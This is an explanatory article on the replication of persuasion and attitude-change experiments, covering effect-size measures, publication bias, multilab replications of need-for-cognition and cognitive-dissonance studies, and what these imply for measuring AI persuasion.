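# Replication of Persuasion and Attitude-Change Research, and What It Implies for AI Persuasion

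## How persuasion is measured and why published effects run too large

Persuasion researchers study how messages, conversations and requests change what people think and do. Psychologists have run experiments on this since the mid-twentieth century, and political scientists, economists and health researchers have added thousands more. The basic design has changed little. Researchers randomly assign people to see a message or not, ask everyone the same questions afterwards, and compare the groups' answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, researchers attribute the difference to the message.

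In the 2010s, teams of researchers began to repeat well-known experiments with more participants and an analysis fixed before anyone saw the data. Some famous effects vanished and many shrank. Experiments on AI persuasion now use the same design as the older studies. A participant rates a political issue, discusses it with a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), and then rates it again. The older results were inflated mostly by how effects were measured and calculated, and the same problems could inflate the AI results too.

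### Attitudes, intentions and behaviour

To test whether a message worked, an experimenter has to choose what to measure. Albarracín and Zhou (2025), in *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome*, distinguish beliefs, which are judgements of probability, from attitudes, which are evaluations, and behaviours, which are overt actions. Someone can believe that a carbon tax would cut emissions, dislike the tax, and vote for the party that proposes it. Attitude change is a shift in how favourably a person rates an issue, group, candidate or claim, usually measured on a questionnaire scale. A stated intention ("I will vote", "I will get the vaccine") sits between attitude and behaviour, and participants can state one without having to act on it. Compliance means doing what someone asks, whether or not any attitude has changed. For example, a householder may sign a petition only so that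 the canvasser will leave.

Which type of message seems more persuasive can depend on which outcome a study measures. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies), compared health messages that used statistics with ones that told a story. Statistics had a stronger influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had a stronger influence on intentions.

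O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, treat belief, attitude, intention and behaviour as interchangeable outcomes, because earlier work by O'Keefe found the same average effect whichever one researchers measured. That may well hold for the comparisons they review, which are between versions of a message, but it doesn't show how many votes a ten-point shift in attitude would produce.

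Campaign researchers often ask people how persuasive they find a draft message, but these ratings are an even weaker measure. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 comparisons between such ratings and attitudes, found a correlation of 0.41 after correcting for unreliable measurement. The ratings therefore account for about 17% (0.41 squared) of the variation in attitudes.

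Measured effects also depend on setting and timing. In a survey experiment, recruited and usually paid participants see a message or hold a conversation and then answer questions, often within minutes. In a field experiment, the persuasion attempt reaches people where they would ordinarily encounter it, and they may not notice it. Persistence is the share of the initial effect that remains at a later measurement, so a questionnaire given right after the message cannot measure it.

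### Putting a number on the effect

Suppose people who read a message rate a policy at 60 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who did not read it rate it at 50. Whether ten points is a large difference depends on how much people's ratings vary. Cohen's d divides the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average. With a standard deviation of 28, ten points is d = 10/28 = 0.36. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

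Pearson's r expresses the same effect as a correlation between −1 and 1. For two groups of equal size, r = d/√(d² + 4), so d = 0.36 becomes r = 0.18. The square of r gives the share of the variation in answers associated with reading the message, here about 3%. At this effect size, a randomly chosen reader would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-reader about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

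Percentage points are more ambiguous, because researchers use the term both for points on a 0–100 attitude scale, as in the example, and for changes in the share of people who do something, such as ten more in every hundred voting. The second kind has no fixed equivalent in d. Under the usual odds-ratio conversion, a rise in turnout from 50% to 60% is about d = 0.22, while a rise from 5% to 15% is about d = 0.67.

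The effect size also depends on which standard deviation is used as the denominator. Many experiments ask for the same rating before and after the message. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 28 and the two correlate at 0.9, individual changes have a standard deviation of about 12.5. Dividing the same ten-point change by 12.5 instead of 28 raises d from 0.36 to 0.80, even though the message persuaded people no further.

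An effect size also depends on what is being compared. O'Keefe and Hoeken gathered meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies of 30 choices in message design, such as whether to use a story or statistics, or whether to stress gains or losses. The median of the average effects was r = 0.10, or about d = 0.20. O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that this is the difference between two messages, so two excellent messages would show only a small effect. It doesn't measure how much either message persuades people compared with no message.

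They also ask how consistent the advantage is. A 95% confidence interval gives the plausible range for the average effect. A 95% prediction interval gives the plausible range for the effect in the next single study, and it is wider because effects vary across settings. For the design choices they reviewed, prediction intervals typically included both negative and positive effects, so the format that is more persuasive on average may be less persuasive in a given case.

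### How a small effect becomes a large published one

Suppose a message supporting a policy has a true effect of d = 0.2, and a researcher tests it with 20 people in each group. By chance, one group will contain more people who already liked the policy, so the estimate will miss the true effect. The typical size of that miss, called the standard error, is √(2/20), or about 0.32, which is larger than the effect itself.

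Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if a difference at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time when the message has no effect. Here that requires an estimate of at least about 0.64 in either direction. An estimate equal to the true effect of 0.2 would therefore not be significant, and any significant estimate would be more than three times the size of the true effect.

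Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size. In this design it is about 9%, so if a hundred teams ran the experiment, about nine would get a significant result. Those nine estimates would average about 0.78 in size, four times the true effect, and roughly one significant result in twenty would wrongly suggest that the message had backfired.

If journals accept the nine and the other ninety-one teams put their results in a drawer, readers learn that the message has a large effect. That is publication bias, and it needs no misconduct at all: every one of the nine teams may have reported its data with complete honesty. The overestimation that follows goes by the name of effect inflation, or the winner's curse. Larger samples remove it:

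| People per group | Standard error | Smallest significant estimate | Power | Average size of significant estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 9% | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 29% | 0.37 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 81% | 0.22 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | over 99.9% | 0.20 |

With 2,000 people per group, practically every experiment gives a significant result, so a journal that publishes only significant results leaves out almost none of them, and the average published effect is close to the true one.

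This table uses a method from Gelman and Carlin (2014). *Beyond Power Calculations* proposed that researchers report, alongside power, the chance that a significant estimate has the wrong sign and the average factor by which significant estimates exaggerate the true effect. At 80% power, the exaggeration factor is only 1.12. Exaggeration becomes a problem below 50% power, and wrong signs become a problem below about 10%.

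A sample is small or large relative to the effect being studied. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study by Kanazawa (2007) with 2,972 respondents, which reported that 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, against 48% for everyone else, a statistically significant difference. But known influences on the sex ratio at birth rarely exceed a percentage point or two, and the standard error here was 3.3 points. Even if the true difference were one point, which Gelman and Carlin consider far too generous, a significant result from this design would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would exaggerate the effect about eightfold.

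Inflated estimates also lead to follow-up studies that are too small, whose significant results are inflated in turn. A researcher who reads that d is 0.78 and plans a follow-up with 80% power will recruit about 27 people per group. With a true effect of 0.2, that study has about 10% power, and reaching 80% would take nearly 400 people per group. Gelman and Carlin therefore want researchers to base the assumed effect on outside information, never on the striking result that prompted the new study.

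Selective reporting makes the problem worse because it can produce a significant result even when the message has no effect. If an experimenter measures attitude, intention and behaviour, can keep or drop inattentive participants, and can choose whether to adjust for party membership, there are twelve possible analyses. If these were independent and the message had no effect, the chance that at least one would reach significance would be 46%, rather than the nominal 5%. The analyses overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Stopping data collection when the result looks good, and recruiting twenty more people when it doesn't, also raises the chance of a false positive. Most researchers who do these things probably think they are exploring their data.

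### Looking for the missing studies

A meta-analysis averages the studies that researchers can find, so if those studies are biased, the average is too. Combining them also narrows the confidence interval, which can make the biased average look reliable. Statisticians have devised several ways to detect this bias and correct for it.

The funnel plot is the simplest check for publication bias. It places each study's effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. Without bias, the large studies cluster near the true effect and the small ones scatter evenly to both sides, forming an upside-down funnel. If small studies with non-significant results are missing, one lower corner is empty. An empty corner can also have other causes. Small studies may use more intensive treatments that really do have larger effects, or researchers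 who expect a large effect may reasonably recruit fewer people. When every study is small, the plot has no precise studies to compare them with.

Egger's test measures funnel-plot asymmetry. It fits a line through the studies, giving more weight to the precise ones, to test whether the effect grows with the standard error. With fewer than about ten studies, it often fails to detect bias. It can also give false positives when effects are expressed as d, because the standard error of d is calculated partly from d itself. A positive result shows that small studies report larger effects, but it doesn't show why.

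Some analysts go further and use the line to estimate the corrected effect, taking its value where the standard error would be zero, as in an infinitely large study. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 and three published trials, with 20, 100 and 400 people per group, each report the average significant estimate for their size from the table above (0.78, 0.37 and 0.22). Their precision-weighted average is 0.27, which is too high. A line fitted to them gives about 0.07 at zero standard error, which is much too low. Fitting the estimates against the square of the standard error instead gives about 0.20. But this second method tends to overestimate when the true effect is zero, so the analyst needs to know roughly how large the true effect is to choose the right correction.

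Selection models correct for the publication filter directly by jointly estimating how the true effects vary across studies and how much less likely a non-significant result is to be published. In the earlier example of a hundred trials with 20 people per group, if all nine significant results were published but only one in ten of the others, the published average would be a little over 0.4, about twice the true effect of 0.2. A model that correctly estimated the one-in-ten ratio would in effect count each published non-significant trial ten times, which would bring the average back to 0.2. This requires many studies, including some with non-significant results, and a realistic assumption about how selection works. Selection is easy to model when publication depends on a sharp threshold, but much harder when researchers adjust their analyses to get across it.

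Each correction of this kind replaces the missing data with an assumption rather than recovering them. Under different assumptions, the same literature can show a solid effect or none. This is why meta-analyses of nudges and of AI persuasion are so open to dispute.

### Running the experiment again

The alternative is to collect new data. The textbook chapter *Replication Studies* distinguishes direct from conceptual replication by the researcher's intent. In a direct replication, the researcher keeps the procedure as close to the original as practical and intends no change that would alter the effect. In a conceptual replication, the researcher deliberately varies something to see whether the effect generalises. A successful conceptual replication is more valuable than a successful direct one, but a failed one is hard to interpret because the original effect may never have existed, or the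 change may have removed it.

Even a direct replication that finds no effect has three possible explanations. The original result may have been a fluke, the replication may have missed a real effect, or a difference between the studies that everyone thought irrelevant may matter. A condition that makes an effect larger, smaller or absent is called a moderator, and defenders of an original finding often appeal to one that nobody had noticed. They are sometimes right. In the chapter's example, Freedman and Fraser telephoned householders in 1966 with a small request and later asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards. More than half of those who had agreed to the small request said yes. Few people today would agree to that for a stranger on the phone, so a failed replication would more likely reflect how people now respond to such calls than a mistake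 in the original finding about small requests.

Showing that two studies disagree is also surprisingly hard. The direct test divides the difference between their effects by the combined standard error. If an original study with 30 people per group found d = 0.6 and a replication with 150 per group found exactly zero, the difference would be about 2.1 standard errors, just past the usual threshold for significance. If the replication had instead found 0.2, a third of the original effect, the two would not differ significantly. The original is hard to contradict because its estimate is so imprecise.

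Multi-lab replications deal with both problems. Many laboratories run the same protocol and report every result. Twenty laboratories with 100 people per group have a combined 2,000 per group, the sample size in the table's bottom row. Because the sites differ in country, language and participants, comparing their results also tests whether unnoticed moderators matter much. But if the shared protocol is poorly suited to the present day, it fails at every site.

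Preregistration works earlier in the process. Researchers post a dated public record of their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data, so readers can tell a planned test from one chosen out of twelve afterward. The record also includes studies that were never published. But a plan only constrains the analysis if it is specific and someone checks the finished paper against it.

### The record

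*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) made replication a public issue. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies published in three psychology journals in 2008, using original materials where they could and showing their plans to the original authors in advance. Of the original studies, 97 had reported significant results, and 35 of those (36%) were significant again. The average effect fell from r = 0.40 to r = 0.20.

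Persuasion research belongs mostly to social psychology, where findings replicated less often than in cognitive psychology. Of 31 studies from the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 7 replicated, and the average r fell from 0.29 in the original studies to 0.07 in the replications. In the cognitive psychology journal, 13 of 27 studies replicated. One likely reason for the gap is that cognitive psychologists more often test the same person under both conditions, which removes much of the noise from differences between people.

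Real but inflated effects can produce nearly the same replication rate as a literature with many false ones, so the 36% does not prove that most of psychology is false, though it has often been cited as proof. The replications had about 92% power on average, but that was power to detect effects as large as those originally reported. If every original effect were real but half as large as reported, a replication with that design would have reached significance only about 39% of the time.

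The best current evidence comes from SCORE, a programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. Counted by paper, 49.3% replicated, meaning that the replication found a significant result with the same pattern. Another 9.7% gave a significant result with the opposite pattern. The median effect fell from medium in the original studies (r = 0.25, or about d = 0.52) to small in the replications (r = 0.10, or d = 0.20). Replication rates were similar in psychology (49% of 58 papers) and political science (52% of 15).

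The replication rate depends partly on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions, and the rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The strictest requires the original effect to lie within the replication's confidence interval. The most lenient pools the original and new data and tests the combined result, so any luck or bias that inflated the original effect also makes a successful replication more likely.

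Some of the decline was bound to happen because the SCORE teams replicated only positive results. Any estimate is part true effect and part luck, and choosing significant results favours estimates inflated by luck that is unlikely to recur in a new sample. This is regression to the mean, and it would occur even if every researcher were scrupulous. To find out how much the SCORE teams' own selection added, Tyner and colleagues took 200 papers and extracted every outcome, significant or not. Of 3,066 claims, 2,747 (89.6%) were significant, so picking only positive results excluded about a tenth of the published claims. Most of the filtering must have come earlier, when authors chose what to report and journals chose what to accept. Honest testing could produce a rate near 90% only if almost every hypothesis were true and almost every study well powered, and in that case far more than half of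 the replications should have succeeded.

The sample has its own selection problem, because teams mostly replicated papers where they could afford to. They started work on 198 of 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164. The decline was concentrated in replications that gathered new data, where the median r fell from 0.28 to 0.11. In replications that used existing datasets, it fell from 0.13 to 0.10, as the original effects were smaller and had much less room to shrink.

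The closest comparison for AI persuasion is with experiments on paid participants recruited online. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2025), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues started from 41 experiments run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and published in the journal *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018. They gave 162 social scientists 50 dollars each to trade on which findings would replicate, and used each finding's final price as the market's estimate of the probability that it would. The team then reran the twelve experiments with the highest prices, the twelve with the lowest, and two chosen at random. The replications had an average of 1,018 participants, compared with 292 in the originals. The team aimed for 90% power to detect two thirds of the original effect, which largely avoids the problem in the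 2015 project.

Fourteen of the 26 findings replicated: ten of the twelve that traders rated most likely to replicate, four of the twelve they rated least likely, and neither of the two chosen at random. The average effect fell from d = 0.56 to d = 0.25, or 45% of the original. Halving every published effect would be a poor correction, because hardly any single finding shrank by about that much. The fourteen that replicated kept about 70% of their original size, and the twelve that failed kept about 3%. *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments*, an earlier project on experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, reports almost the same figure for real effects, 71%. A new finding is therefore likely to lose about a third of its size if the effect is real and nearly all of it if not, and the traders' results show that informed people can estimate the odds fairly well before anyone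 collects new data.

Holzmeister and colleagues judge their replication rate comparable to that of laboratory experiments, which weakens the suspicion that online participants are a special problem. But replication doesn't remove flaws that the original study and its replication share. Tyner and colleagues note about replication in general that two studies with the same flawed measure will produce similar results. In persuasion research, the obvious candidate for such a flaw is a demand effect, a change in answers that occurs because participants guess what the researchers hope to find. Someone who has just spent ten minutes with a chatbot that argued for a carbon tax can easily make that guess when asked about carbon taxes. Adding two thousand participants would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

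## Strong and weak arguments: the need-for-cognition study

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model around 1980. *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?* (Kerr, Schultz and colleagues, 2015) reports that advertising researchers cite it more often than any other theory. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) set out an early version of the model with two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people judge a claim by examining the arguments for it. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as the speaker's authority or how many people already agree.

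The route someone takes depends on motivation and ability. People examine arguments more carefully when buying a house than when buying detergent, and they scrutinize a clear text more than a difficult one. The route matters because, in the model, attitudes that come from thinking last longer and predict behaviour better than those that come from cues.

People also differ in how much they enjoy thinking. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition and measure it with a questionnaire. Cacioppo, Petty and colleagues (1986), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Persuasion*, found that high scorers were more likely to think about the issue in a message. If the model is right, the quality of the arguments should affect high scorers more than low scorers.

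### The 1983 experiment

Cacioppo, Petty and Morris (1983) tested this prediction in *Effects of Need for Cognition on Message Evaluation, Recall, and Persuasion*. In their first study, they invited students who had scored in the top or bottom third on need for cognition. The reported statistics imply about 114 participants. Each student read either strong or weak arguments for requiring undergraduates at their university to pass a comprehensive exam, then rated the arguments' quality and persuasiveness.

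Petty and Cacioppo used exam arguments like these in many experiments. One strong argument cites a five-year study at Duke University, where average grades rose by 31% after the exam was introduced, compared with 8% at similar universities without one. Another is that the exam leads to higher starting salaries. The weak arguments cite benefits such as more support from parents, or even count greater student anxiety as an advantage. To sort the arguments, Petty and Cacioppo told people to think about them, and classed an argument as strong if it prompted mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it prompted mostly unfavourable ones.

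The experiment produced two results that are easy to confuse, a main effect of argument quality and an interaction between argument quality and need for cognition. Suppose students who enjoy thinking rate the strong arguments 8 out of 10 and the weak ones 4, while the other students rate them 7 and 5. The gap between strong and weak arguments is four points in the first group and two in the second. The main effect is the average of the two gaps, three points, and the interaction is the difference between them, two points. Only the interaction tests whether argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking.

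Cacioppo, Petty and Morris found both effects, and both were large. The usual measure of effect size in designs like this is partial eta squared, which is the variation associated with an effect divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. For a single comparison, it equals F/(F + df), where F is the test statistic and df is roughly the number of participants. The main effect had F = 160.86 with df = 110, which gives 160.86/270.86, or 0.59. The interaction had F = 22.45 with the same df, which gives 0.17.

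For two groups of equal size, partial eta squared (η²) converts to Cohen's d as d = 2√(η²/(1 − η²)), so an η² of 0.59 is about d = 2.4. At that size, a randomly chosen reader of the strong arguments would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the weak ones about 95% of the time.

### Many Labs 3

*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the study more than thirty years later, as one of ten in a multi-lab replication. The project mainly tested whether psychological effects change over the academic semester, as students get tired and less keen ones sign up. Twenty North American universities ran the same session, and 2,365 students provided usable data on the exam arguments.

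Participants in the replication still rated strong arguments higher than weak ones, but partial eta squared fell from 0.59 to 0.033 (from about d = 2.4 to d = 0.37). The interaction between argument strength and need for cognition fell from 0.17 to 0.00005 (95% CI from 0 to 0.002) and wasn't significant at any of the twenty sites. A sample of this size has about 80% power to detect a partial eta squared of 0.003, about a fiftieth of the original interaction, so low power cannot explain the result.

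The two studies differed in several ways. The original need-for-cognition questionnaire had 34 items, but Ebersole and colleagues used six to save time. The questionnaire's reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.87 to 0.67. A less reliable measure makes an interaction look smaller, but by the standard correction this would have reduced an interaction of 0.17 only to about 0.14. The team also included students with middling scores, whereas the 1983 study compared only the top and bottom thirds. When they reanalysed only those thirds, the interaction was still not significant.

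The outcome was the average of five questions about the quality of the arguments, so it measured students' opinions of the message rather than their attitudes towards the exam. Such ratings are weak evidence of attitudes, but a textbook figure, Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*, shows the 1983 pattern in attitudes towards the exam too.

The fall in the main effect is harder to explain. The confidence interval around the 1983 estimate is roughly d = 1.9 to d = 2.9, so a true effect of 0.37 would almost never produce an estimate that large by chance, even if journals published only significant findings. Something about the materials, the setting or the students must have differed. The replication students may have skimmed the arguments because they had ten unrelated tasks to finish in about half an hour.

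If so, the missing interaction is less surprising. Researchers who use the model, including Petty, Fleming and colleagues, treat the gap between ratings of strong and weak arguments as a measure of how much people are thinking. By that measure, the students in Many Labs 3 were thinking much less than the students in 1983. If hardly anyone examines the arguments, how much people enjoy thinking will have little effect on their ratings.

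To test this explanation, Ebersole and colleagues checked whether the interaction was larger at sites where the main effect was larger. If anything, it was smaller (r = −0.39, p = 0.087). But each site had only about 118 students on average, and they found little sign that the project's effects truly varied between sites. Most of the differences between sites were probably noise, so this check is weak evidence either way.

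### The dispute over the protocol

Petty and Cacioppo replied in the same journal in 2016 with *Methodological choices have predictable consequences in replicating studies on motivation to think*. They drew on research since 1983 to argue that features of the Many Labs 3 protocol could have hidden the interaction. The Many Labs 3 team had asked Petty for advice while designing the study, but he and Cacioppo raised these objections after the results were in.

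Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017), in *Replicating and fixing failed replications*, then tested some of these objections by comparing the Many Labs 3 protocol with a revised one that they considered optimal. The interaction appeared only with the revised protocol. Wegener and Fabrigar (2018), in *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, argue that replicators should do this kind of testing themselves, because researchers learn little about a theory from a replication whose result has several possible explanations.

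Some of the Many Labs 3 researchers then repeated the new experiment at nine sites, with 1,219 participants in total (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017, *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*). With the revised protocol, they found the interaction (p < 0.001), with an effect size of f² = 0.025 and a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.056. This measure divides the variation an effect explains by the variation left unexplained, so it equals η²/(1 − η²). The 1983 interaction was about 0.20 on the same scale, or about eight times as large.

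Because f² is a squared measure, it makes the decline look steeper than d would. On the square-root scale, the interaction kept about 35% of its original size. That is still only half the average share kept by the online experiments that Holzmeister and colleagues replicated successfully.

The nine-site study did not confirm that the revised protocol worked better than the Many Labs 3 protocol. The difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.135). Luttrell, Petty and Xu's estimates of the interaction and of their protocol's advantage both fell outside the nine-site study's confidence intervals.

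That non-significant difference doesn't show that the protocols are equivalent. If half the participants received each version, and the Many Labs 3 version produced no interaction, the study had a little under an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the much larger Many Labs 3 sample, the confidence interval for the interaction ended at 0.002, below the 0.006 where the interval for the revised protocol began. This suggests that the protocol does matter, although the two samples were different students in different years, and only the nine-site study compared the protocols directly.

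Petty and his colleagues can fairly claim that the interaction is real under suitable conditions. Kerr and colleagues recall that a 1989 meta-analysis by Johnson and Eagly raised the concern that only researchers associated with Petty and Cacioppo could get results that fitted the model. The 2017 result answers that concern, because the nine-site team had reported the failed replication the year before and so had no obvious stake in rescuing the theory.

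The replicators can fairly claim that the published effect was far too large. With about 114 students, an interaction needs a partial eta squared of at least 0.034 to be significant, which is more than the 0.024 the nine-site study found. A study of that size would detect the smaller effect only about 40% of the time, and 80% power would require around 320 people. Ebersole and colleagues therefore recommend the revised protocol with large samples, even though they could not show that it was better.

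### Which result supports the theory

FORRT, an organisation that promotes open research, keeps an atlas of replications. Its entry for the 1983 paper, *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, lists only Many Labs 3 and records the outcome as "mixed", because the main effect replicated and the interaction did not. It omits the nine-site study, which still appears to be the best large test of the interaction. "Mixed" could make the theory sound better supported than it is, because almost anyone would expect the main effect, that people rate good arguments above bad ones, with or without the theory.

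Many Labs 3 originally set out to replicate the interaction. The team added the main effect after seeing the overall results, because an interaction that was absent everywhere could not show whether effects changed over the semester. *An open review of Many Labs 3*, a blog post about the project, treats the higher ratings for strong arguments as a validity check, showing that the students read the messages and the procedure worked.

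Petty and Cacioppo's definition of a strong argument is also circular. They defined strong arguments as the ones that people like when they think about them, so strong arguments must, by definition, persuade people who are thinking. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe pointed this out in 1990 and compared the finding to discovering that bachelors are unmarried. If an experiment found otherwise, the researchers would conclude that they had chosen the wrong arguments, and would not count the result against the model.

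*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) partly answers this. Two judges analysed the eighteen standard exam arguments with a set of critical questions, such as whether an effect had other plausible causes. They gave unfavourable answers to about 3% of the questions for the strong arguments and about 25% for the weak ones. The strong arguments are better by this independent standard, so the main effect shows that readers respond to some real difference between the two sets.

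But readers may not be responding to the reasoning. Areni and Lutz (1988) asked participants how likely the exam was to have the consequence stated in each argument, and how desirable that consequence was. Participants rated the strong and weak arguments differently only on desirability. A student can prefer higher salaries to greater anxiety without checking whether the exam would cause either. Similarly, if a chatbot persuades more people when it uses better arguments, that doesn't by itself show that those people thought hard about the arguments.

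Students can also easily be fair-minded about the exam, since few have a long-held position on it. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes recent experiments on subjects such as abortion, where people's existing beliefs affected their judgements more than the quality of the arguments did. The main effect of d = 0.37 may therefore be a poor guide to political persuasion.

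Kerr and colleagues faced the problem of defining strong arguments when they repeated a related 1983 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann. In the original, 160 students read advertisements for a disposable razor that had strong or weak arguments and famous or unknown endorsers. Some of the students expected to choose a razor afterwards. The replication involved 673 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and only three of 27 findings replicated.

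The team had rewritten the arguments because claims such as "floats in water with a minimum of rust" no longer seemed relevant. In the United Kingdom, strong arguments produced more favourable attitudes to the razor, by 0.51 points compared with 2.00 in the original. In the United States and Australia, participants found the new strong arguments no more persuasive than the weak ones. This could be evidence against the model, or the arguments could have been badly chosen. We cannot tell which from those two countries' data without a separate standard for what makes an argument strong.

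## Arguing against one's own view: the cognitive dissonance essay

People can also change their own minds, sometimes by arguing for a position they reject. In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort when two of their thoughts contradict each other, and that they try to relieve it. He called this state cognitive dissonance. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, gives the example of a man who speaks against animal cruelty while eating a steak. He could give up steak, but he may find it easier to decide that ethical farming does animals no real harm.

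In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had participants do a boring task and paid some of them to tell the next participant that it was interesting. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more interesting than those who received $20 did. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 is a good enough reason to lie, whereas someone who lies for $1 can resolve the contradiction between what they said and what they believed only by deciding that the task wasn't so dull.

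Researchers later varied choice instead of payment, in a procedure they call induced compliance. Students write an essay in favour of a policy they oppose. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to write. Students who agreed freely can't blame the instruction for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance than the others and move further towards the policy.

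Both groups have to think up arguments for the policy. If thinking up arguments alone persuades people, both groups' attitudes should change by the same amount. Extra change in the free-choice group would need another explanation, and for decades dissonance researchers treated that extra change as their main evidence.

### Croyle and Cooper's thirty students

In 1983 Croyle and Cooper ran a version of this experiment about banning alcohol on campus. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) chose it for replication in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* because it was better designed than most. Many dissonance studies measure attitudes only after the essay, but Croyle and Cooper also measured them one to three weeks earlier, and they invited only students who opposed the ban.

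They assigned thirty students to three groups of ten. One group wrote in favour of the ban after being reminded that they could refuse, and another was told to write in favour of it. The third group, also free to refuse, wrote against the ban, which was consistent with their beliefs. The students who had freely argued for the ban changed their attitudes more than the other two groups, with an effect of d = 2.40 (95% CI from 1.40 to 3.37). Meta-analyses of induced compliance give much smaller average effects, 0.81 (Kenworthy and colleagues) and 0.51 (Kim and colleagues).

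With ten people per group, a difference between two groups has to reach about d = 0.94 to be significant, so publishing only significant results inflates estimates, but that alone cannot explain an estimate of 2.40. If choice and essay topic had no effect, a test statistic as large as Croyle and Cooper's would turn up about once in a million experiments, and there are nowhere near that many unpublished studies. Either the effect was real and large among those students, or something in the procedure helped to produce it.

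Vaidis and colleagues describe two common features of dissonance experiments that could make students seem to have changed their minds. The experimenter who asks a student to write the essay usually knows which group the student is in, and may unintentionally convey the expected answer. Researchers also usually drop students who refuse to write the essay or who argue for the wrong side, which can remove around 20% of a group. The strongest opponents of a policy are the most likely to refuse, especially if someone has just reminded them that they may. Dropping them leaves milder opponents in the free-choice group, so its members will seem to have changed their minds.

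### The replication in 39 laboratories

Vaidis and colleagues recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries and ran the study in 14 languages. The journal approved the design and analysis plan before data collection began. The team calculated that 1,760 participants would give 95% power to find all the predicted differences, even if the effects were as small as d = 0.20 for choice and 0.25 for the essay.

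In most laboratories, students rated several university policies at least a week before the main session. At that session, they did a short unrelated task and then read that a university committee was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. (One laboratory used harder exams as the unpopular policy instead, and another used 6 a.m. classes.) Two of the three groups had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs in favour of the policy, which the committee would supposedly read. The experimenter told one of these groups to begin, and told the other that taking part was completely up to them. Students in the second group agreed aloud and signed a form. The third group had the same free choice but wrote about other topics that future committees should investigate.

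The experimenters knew which students had a free choice, because they had to offer it aloud, but they didn't know which of those students would write about fees and which about a neutral topic.

After exclusions, 3,822 students from 38 laboratories remained. The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 9. The rows for earlier attitudes and attitude change cover only students who had answered before the session.

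| Measure | Free choice, essay for the policy | Told to write, essay for the policy | Free choice, neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to refuse | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy before | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support for the policy after | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |

The choice manipulation worked. Students with a free choice felt much freer to refuse than students who had been told to write (d = 0.77, 95% CI from 0.69 to 0.84). Yet the two groups ended with almost the same attitudes (d = −0.03, CI from −0.10 to 0.04) and had changed by almost the same amount (d = 0.017, CI from −0.071 to 0.11). The upper ends of both attitude intervals are far below the smaller meta-analytic average of 0.51.

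The essay itself did make a difference. Students who had freely argued for the policy were more favourable to it afterwards than students who had written a neutral essay (d = 0.26, CI from 0.18 to 0.34), and their attitudes had changed more (d = 0.31, CI from 0.22 to 0.41). They still strongly opposed it, at 2.60 out of 9. Buttlar and colleagues describe a shift of about one point among those who argued for the policy, but the neutral group shifted nearly half as much. Attitudes started at about 1.6 on a scale that begins at 1, so most students could hardly have answered lower the second time.

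In their main analysis, Vaidis and colleagues included students who had disobeyed the essay instructions. They then repeated the analysis without them, which removed 11% of the free-choice group that wrote for the policy and 6% of the group told to write. The difference in final attitudes moved from −0.03 to 0.015, which is still practically zero, though selective dropout would shift it in the same direction. In a study with ten people per group, dropping one or two could change the result far more.

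### What changed the essay writers' minds

Festinger's original theory predicts the difference between the policy essay and the neutral essay, since he held that inconsistency causes dissonance and did not require choice. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers comments that the result "tends to support the core hypothesis" of the theory. But inconsistency wasn't the only difference between the groups, since only the policy essay group had spent five minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees.

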